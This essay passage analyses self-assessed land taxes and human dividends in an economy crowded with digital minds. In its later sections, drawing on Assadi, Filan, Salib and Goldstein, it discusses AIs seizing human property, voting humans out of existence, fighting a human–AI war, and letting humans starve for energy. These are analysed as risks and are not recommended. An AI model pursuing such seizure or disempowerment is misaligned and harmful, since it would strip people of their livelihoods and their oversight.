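Shulman and Bostrom compare the rapid copying of digital minds to a machine that turned garden waste into a human baby every few minutes. Any society with such a machine would soon limit its use, perhaps with a quota or by making the parents deposit enough money to support the child. A similar deposit for each new digital mind could protect the dividend. At a return of 5 percent, $12,500 would pay one new mind $625 a year forever, so nobody else's dividend would fall. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that a person who makes copies might have to share one vote with them. The person and the copies could share one dividend too.

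Another solution is to fix humans' share of the revenue. If humans received half and digital minds the other half, each human would get $312.50 and each of the 72 billion digital minds would get about $35. Making more copies would reduce only the digital minds' payments. This seems fairer to digital minds than excluding them and much safer for humans than an equal dividend, though somebody would have to justify choosing one half over any other share.

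### Spending that a government decides

A government might pay a small dividend or none. According to David Henderson's review for the Cato Institute, *Radical Markets* proposes that the United States use about half the revenue to replace existing taxes on capital, corporations, property and inheritance and to close the budget deficit. The other half would give each resident about $5,300 a year. Henderson objects that a family worth $2 million would owe $140,000 a year. By the formula, though, its wealth would fall to about $833,000 and its tax to about $58,000. A family of four would receive $21,200, enough to cover the tax on wealth that had been worth about $727,000 before the law passed.

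Tax cuts on capital would do little for humans if digital minds owned most of it. Suppose a government collected $5 trillion and used half to cut taxes on capital. If digital minds held 90 percent of capital, they would receive $2.25 trillion of the tax cut, even if the law reserved the entire dividend for humans.

Public works raise a similar problem. Posner and Weyl see an advantage in funding them from this tax, because a local government that makes property more valuable collects more revenue. This rewards a town for building good schools and parks while families set the price of land, but a power line might bring in more revenue if digital bidders set it. Suppose a town can spend $100 million on either a school or a power line. If the school raises yields by $6 million a year and the power line by $15 million, a 2.5 percent tax brings the town $2 million from the school and $5 million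 from the power line.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, fear that governments that rely on taxes on AI capital will lose their reason to look after citizens, as some governments that rely on oil have. The worry is reasonable, since a government that doesn't need its people's work or taxes has less to lose by neglecting them, though their claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is plainly untrue of the last two. A fixed cash payment to each person would at least make neglect easy to notice. Whether humans could keep such a rule in force depends on who controls the law.

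### Taxing land after human labor loses its value

Most governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the largest share of output that a tax on wages can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is half of output when capital gets a third of income, and under 10 percent of output when capital gets 90 percent.

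Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while humans still do most of the consuming. They would also tax fixed factors, which are things nobody can make more of, such as unimproved land, radio spectrum and orbital slots. Taxing land doesn't reduce its supply, whereas taxing servers discourages people from building them. If consumption taxes can't go high enough, Korinek and Lockwood would raise the tax on fixed factors until people who own more of these factors no longer tend to be better off than others.

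Their argument is therefore stronger for taxing Marta's plot than for a self-assessed tax on a whole server hall, which would also fall on the building and chips.

In a later stage of their model, an AI entity owns all the capital and humans live on what the government takes from it. They compare the problem to deciding how much to harvest each year from a growing tree. The AI entity spends part of its output on its own aims, the government takes a fraction τ of what remains, and the rest grows for another year. In the simplest version, the best rate is

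τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. With β at 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. If the government took 5 percent instead, people would consume a quarter more at first, but the capital would grow about 1 percent more slowly each year, and after 22 years they would be consuming less than under the lower rate. When people care more about keeping consumption steady and capital is very productive, the best rate rises to about 11 percent.

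Taking more of the rent from land doesn't reduce the amount of land available next year, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax pure rents at rates approaching 100 percent, on top of the tax on capital. They assume without argument that only humans should benefit, since their model gives no weight to the AI entity's own well-being.

A self-assessed tax can collect nearly all the rent only by driving the property's price close to zero. At a rate of 100 percent a year, the public would take 95 percent of what Marta's house yields, but the house would sell for under $29,000. As the rate rises, a human holder gets less from a sale and has to rely more on the dividend.

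### Cash or a share of the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing wealth by how much control people get over the machines that produce it. Charity from the owners gives people none. A basic income gives them very little, since they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote them. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly. The option that gives people the most control adds a switch that lets them shut down some of the equipment, much as workers can stop production by striking.

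People who want more than cash payments argue that ordinary people gained political power after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers and states needed their work. If nobody needs their work, the payments may stop. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value, especially old people.

A government could use the land tax to build up capital. If it invested $5 trillion a year for ten years and earned 5 percent, the fund would hold about $63 trillion and could pay each human nearly $400 a year, even if a later government abolished the tax. Shares also continue to provide income when a company moves abroad, but this advantage matters less for a tax on land than for one on companies, because land can't move.

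Trammell and Ho also point out that people could spend a basic income on assets they control directly, such as family farms. But under the self-assessed tax, they would control a farm only until a digital bidder bought it.

### Whether income can replace land

The $625 is about $1.70 a day, and at a tax of 5 percent it would let Nora declare a price only $12,500 higher. But a dividend that comes from land is useful because it rises with the rents people have to pay.

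At a tax of 2.5 percent, the public collects a third of the rent from all land. If only humans share this revenue, each person's dividend is enough to rent a third of the land they would have if the world's land were divided equally among humans by value. In the example, land yields $15 trillion a year in rent, or $1,875 per human, so each dividend is $625. If digital bidders drive all rents up tenfold, the dividend rises to $6,250, which is still enough to rent the same amount of land.

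An equal share of the world's land is about 1.9 hectares, and the dividend would cover the rent on about 0.6 hectares of average value. Much of the world's land is desert or ice, which lowers that average. If good farmland costs ten times the average, the dividend would cover about 620 square meters of it, which can grow enough corn to meet the calorie needs of three people. Someone feeding only themselves would therefore have room for a home as well, at least on land of similar value. If 72 billion digital minds also receive equal shares, each dividend would cover only 62 square meters, which feeds less than a third of a person, and further copying would reduce that to almost nothing.

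A humans-only dividend could therefore replace land as a source of food and shelter, if digital owners pay the full tax and someone will rent to humans. The dividend would not give Marta her own street back. Governments could instead provide homes and food directly, which Trammell and Ho call universal basic services, though they note that few people propose it. To do this, a government would need to keep some land out of the bidding.

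The calculation also assumes one worldwide fund. If each country kept its own revenue, Americans would share the tax on data centers in Virginia, while a farmer in a poor country without any would receive only a share of the tax on that country's land.

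## Whether a digital majority would keep the protections

Lawmakers could later repeal the dividend reserved for humans, end the exemption for homes, raise the low tax rates and lift the limits on digital buyers. If the 8 billion humans and 72 billion digital minds in the dividend example had one vote each, humans would have a tenth of the votes. The protections would then last only as long as many digital minds had their own reasons to support them.

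The LessWrong commenter who feared high land taxes thought AIs would have no such reasons. Another commenter suggested buying shares or gold. These would gain value as AIs made the economy grow, probably faster than a land tax rose unless land was especially scarce, and people could profit from them without being useful. The first commenter agreed that this would work if the rules stayed the same, but doubted that 8 trillion AIs who did all the work would let 8 billion useless humans live on their savings. AIs that were indifferent to humans could get more of what they wanted by voting for taxes on land, or even on atoms, so high that humans died out.

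The first commenter compared humans in that position to retired people. The young could gain by voting to kill them and share out their savings. They don't, because they hope to retire themselves, they care about their parents, and they would struggle to organize against old people who hold a lot of power. Only the last reason might restrain AIs, and probably not for long if they were much smarter than humans.

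The second commenter answered that others could then do the same to the AIs. When nobody knows who will be powerful later, the commenter argued, secure property benefits everyone, as long as owners dislike risk or gain from trade and investment. The commenter added that humans even accommodate the Amish. The first commenter asked how much AIs would dislike risk and whether they would be specialized enough to need one another. The second replied only that property rights have tended to be stronger in larger and more technically advanced societies, which doesn't settle either question.

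### Why AIs might fear being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), develops the second commenter's argument. He would let AIs earn wages and own property so that they come to depend on the same legal system as humans. He argues that if AIs then seized what humans own, each AI would wonder whether it was next, and all of them would have less reason to work and invest. This would protect even humans who did not work and lived entirely on rents and dividends.

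Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private wealth comes to about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and divide that wealth among their residents, who would get about $3,000 each. They could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because owners everywhere would stop trusting their own titles, which would cost them far more than they gained.

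He also cites war communism, the Bolshevik policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalizing industry without compensation, requisitioning crops and suppressing private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest fell by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. A civil war caused some of this damage. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people whose work the country needed.

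Filan bases his first objection on that difference. He argues that property rights are valuable because they lead to useful work, and that humans do none in Assadi's future. AIs could therefore take these rights away from everyone who produces nothing without taking them from producers.

Assadi answers that today's producers will not always be producers. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, and the weakest kind still has work when the others propose to take humans' property. It can expect better AIs to replace it one day, leaving it with savings and no job, like the humans. It therefore has reason to oppose a rule that lets those who are productive take property from those who aren't. Even if the best AIs had nothing to fear from such a rule, weaker ones might refuse to keep working for them at the same wages.

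Filan replies that the best AIs could get rid of the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Americans who conquered Alaska could not do anything similar. Assadi points out that the weaker AIs could wreck their computers first, and that small, cheap models may always suit some simple jobs, so the winners would have to rebuild the models they had removed.

Filan also asks why the fear of setting a bad example hasn't stopped people from eating pigs. Assadi says most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, and that pigs don't respect anyone else's life or property. But Filan guesses that even most people who work on AI risk still eat meat.

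How much an AI fears losing its own protections next also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose an AI gains $1,000 a year from stripping humans of their protections until it becomes obsolete, then loses $1,000 a year forever. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, it comes out ahead as long as it stays useful for more than about fourteen years. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a human and applies that rate to each year it experiences, it only has to stay useful for about five calendar days. An AI that didn't discount the future would care much more about the years after it became obsolete.

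Property protections might also be hard to restore once somebody had broken them. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing something from humans. With 200 independent AIs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does, and if that happens, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks AIs might police one another.

Some people doubt that AIs would reason this way. *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post, argues that human life depends on so many particular conditions that many of the goals a superintelligent AI could have would end it. Assadi replies to this kind of worry that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would be safer working to buy them than rebelling against many other AIs. He makes an exception for a single AI that outgrew the whole economy within days, since it would have nobody to fear. On AXRP, he put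 the chance of a disaster such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Those figures don't include the chance that humans survive but lose their land.

### Taking part of what humans own

That outcome came up when Filan asked about seizures that leave the victims something. Assadi had contrasted two American policies toward Native Americans. Thomas Jefferson wanted peoples such as the Cherokee to take up modern farming, after which they might need only a tenth of their land. The United States would give them plows and training in exchange for the rest, in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale, and would recognize their borders around the land they kept. Settlers invaded Cherokee land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokee and removed them altogether.

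Assadi considers Jackson's policy irrational even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other Native American peoples good reason to fight rather than negotiate. But he told Filan that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. He also gives the example of the Mongols, who planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

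His argument therefore gives a digital majority good reasons not to take everything at once, but much weaker reasons not to tax humans heavily or make them sell most of their land. A self-assessed tax with forced sale could achieve roughly what Jefferson wanted. Jefferson's plan also shows that taking part of the land can lead to taking more, because the promise to respect the remaining land didn't last.

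Salib and Goldstein's model of war suggests how little the weaker side might keep. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so each would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. If humans had only a 5 percent chance of winning, they could expect 4 percent. Humans who began with half of all resources would then do better to accept 5 percent than to fight, though they would give up nine-tenths of what they had.

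### What humans would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can keep the peace between humans and AIs, because each side expects to gain more from future exchanges than from one attack. A reader of *Beyond Control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether human lawmakers would confiscate the wealth of AIs that grew rich. Another reader cited the trade model and replied that, after enough exchanges, humans would lose more from confiscation than they gained. A digital majority would have the same reason to hold back only if humans still had something it wanted to buy.

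Human labor could still be valuable to AIs, even if AIs did every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She hires Betty, an accountant who needs an hour and charges $300, because doing the return herself would cost $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computing power might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, and could pay them in energy if it had plenty.

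If the AI is short of energy, the arrangement fails, because humans need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". On Shulman and Bostrom's energy figures, a month of human work would have to be worth more than 120 months of digital work to justify the energy humans use.

Digital minds would bid hardest for human farms when energy and the land to produce it were scarce. Human labor would then be worth least to them, so the trade argument would be weakest when human holders most needed it. Salib and Goldstein hope that very capable AIs would end the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and would then lack only chips, which humans don't need to survive.

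Humans could also lease out their land instead of selling it, which would give them something to trade every year. But the land would exist without its owners, so a digital majority could tax away all the rent without losing anything the owners supply.

Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies or resident foreigners so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even though neither group can generally vote. They attribute this to the trade a government would lose. Foreign companies can also leave or stay away, but Marta can't move her plot. The comparison is therefore more encouraging for humans who work or invest than for those who own land.

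### A tax that binds its authors

Assadi considers three arrangements that might replace property rights for everyone: rights only for one dominant AI, only for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, or only for AIs in general. Each would protect some owners but not others, and an AI may worry about whether the next arrangement will protect it.

A uniform tax makes no such distinction. A digital owner who sees Marta paying 10 percent doesn't have to wonder whether it will be next, because it already pays 10 percent. It can work out what the tax costs and what the revenue buys. The tax breaks no rules and leaves every property title valid.

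Owners seem able to tolerate high taxes. Assadi describes property rights in the Nordic countries as extremely secure, and those countries collect some of the highest taxes in the world. The fear of being next therefore offers humans little protection against a moderate tax that applies to everyone.

The same tax rate can still be much harder for a human to pay. If a plot assessed at $2 million yields $300,000 a year to a digital owner, a 10 percent tax takes $200,000 and leaves that owner with $100,000. To deter a digital buyer, Marta must assess the plot at the same $2 million and pay the $200,000 tax from her salary.

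A sudden rate increase would restore some of the deterrent. A jump from 2.5 to 10 percent would cut the value of that plot from $4 million to $2 million for digital owners too, and anyone planning a server hall would worry about the next increase. A digital majority could avoid most of this by announcing small increases years ahead, though human holders would still have to pay them.

A digital majority could also set different rates for different kinds of property, as Posner and Weyl already recommend for efficiency. A law that charged 10 percent on houses and farms but 0.5 percent on server halls could burden humans more without mentioning them. Such a law would worry older AIs more than a single rate would, because they might reasonably ask whether outdated server halls would be taxed more next.

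Exemptions for humans have the least protection. Repealing one makes the tax more uniform, so a digital majority could present the repeal as closing a loophole. AIs that had never had an exemption would have no reason to feel less secure afterward. AIs that feared losing their own property next might therefore leave Marta's title to her house alone but still repeal the exemption that let her afford to stay there.

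### Which digital owners would side with humans

Human landowners would need allies with their own reasons to dislike a high rate, and some digital landowners would have such reasons. Suppose humans own half of the world's land by value, 1 percent of the 72 billion digital minds own the other half, and everyone receives an equal dividend. Land yields $15 trillion a year, and investors want a return of 5 percent. The table shows what each group gains or loses in a year.

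| Tax rate | Digital mind with no land | Average human | Average digital landowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Gains $62.50 | Loses $250 | Loses $3,400 |
| 5% | Gains $94 | Loses $375 | Loses $5,100 |
| 10% | Gains $125 | Loses $500 | Loses $6,800 |

Digital landowners would lose far more from a higher rate than the average human would, so they have a strong reason to oppose it. But landless digital minds have 89 percent of the votes, and an extra $62.50 is a lot of money for a mind that costs $10 a year to run. Human tenants would gain as much as landless digital minds and might vote with them. If the tax also fell on buildings and computers, a very high rate would leave fewer servers for everyone, which might persuade the landless to settle for a lower rate.

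A reader of *Why Georgism Lost Its Popularity*, another LessWrong post, thinks suburban homeowners are the key obstacle to land taxes today. They have more votes than any other group of landowners, and their home is often their only wealth. Under a digital majority, they would still have a reason to oppose land taxes but would no longer have enough votes to block them.

Owners of server halls would be unreliable allies, because lawmakers could win them over with a tax change that made human homeowners worse off. The owner of a hall that cost $100 million, including $7 million for the site, pays $2.5 million a year when everything is taxed at 2.5 percent. If lawmakers instead taxed land alone at 10 percent, and prices stayed the same, the owner would pay $700,000. Marta's bill would rise from $10,000 to $15,000, because land accounts for $150,000 of the $400,000 she declares.

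Older AIs that lived on rents would have more in common with Marta. Assadi expects future conflicts to involve mixed groups of humans and AIs rather than all AIs against all humans, and retired human and AI owners could form such a group. But an old AI needs the income from land rather than a home on a particular plot, because it can move its software to another building. It might therefore fight for a low tax rate without caring about Marta's right to refuse a sale.

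If votes followed property, as they do in a company, the alliance could keep the rate low for as long as it liked, because humans and digital landowners together own all the land in the example. But humans would then depend on digital landowners and would lose influence with every plot they sold.

Humans could instead keep the vote to themselves. Salib and Goldstein make no strong claim about whether AIs should have political rights, but they suggest that the law could forbid AIs to invest in political influence. They also note that a human government might tax AIs so heavily that their property meant little. Assadi warns that AIs without rights would have a reason to unite against humans. AIs that could own property but not vote would have more to lose from a revolt than AIs with no rights, but they might still resent taxes they had no say in.

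Even an all-human electorate might not protect human landowners. If only humans received the dividend, raising the tax from 2.5 to 10 percent would double each person's dividend from $625 to $1,250 a year, according to the table's figures for land. Human tenants would have good reason to vote for the increase, and Marta could lose her house as a result.
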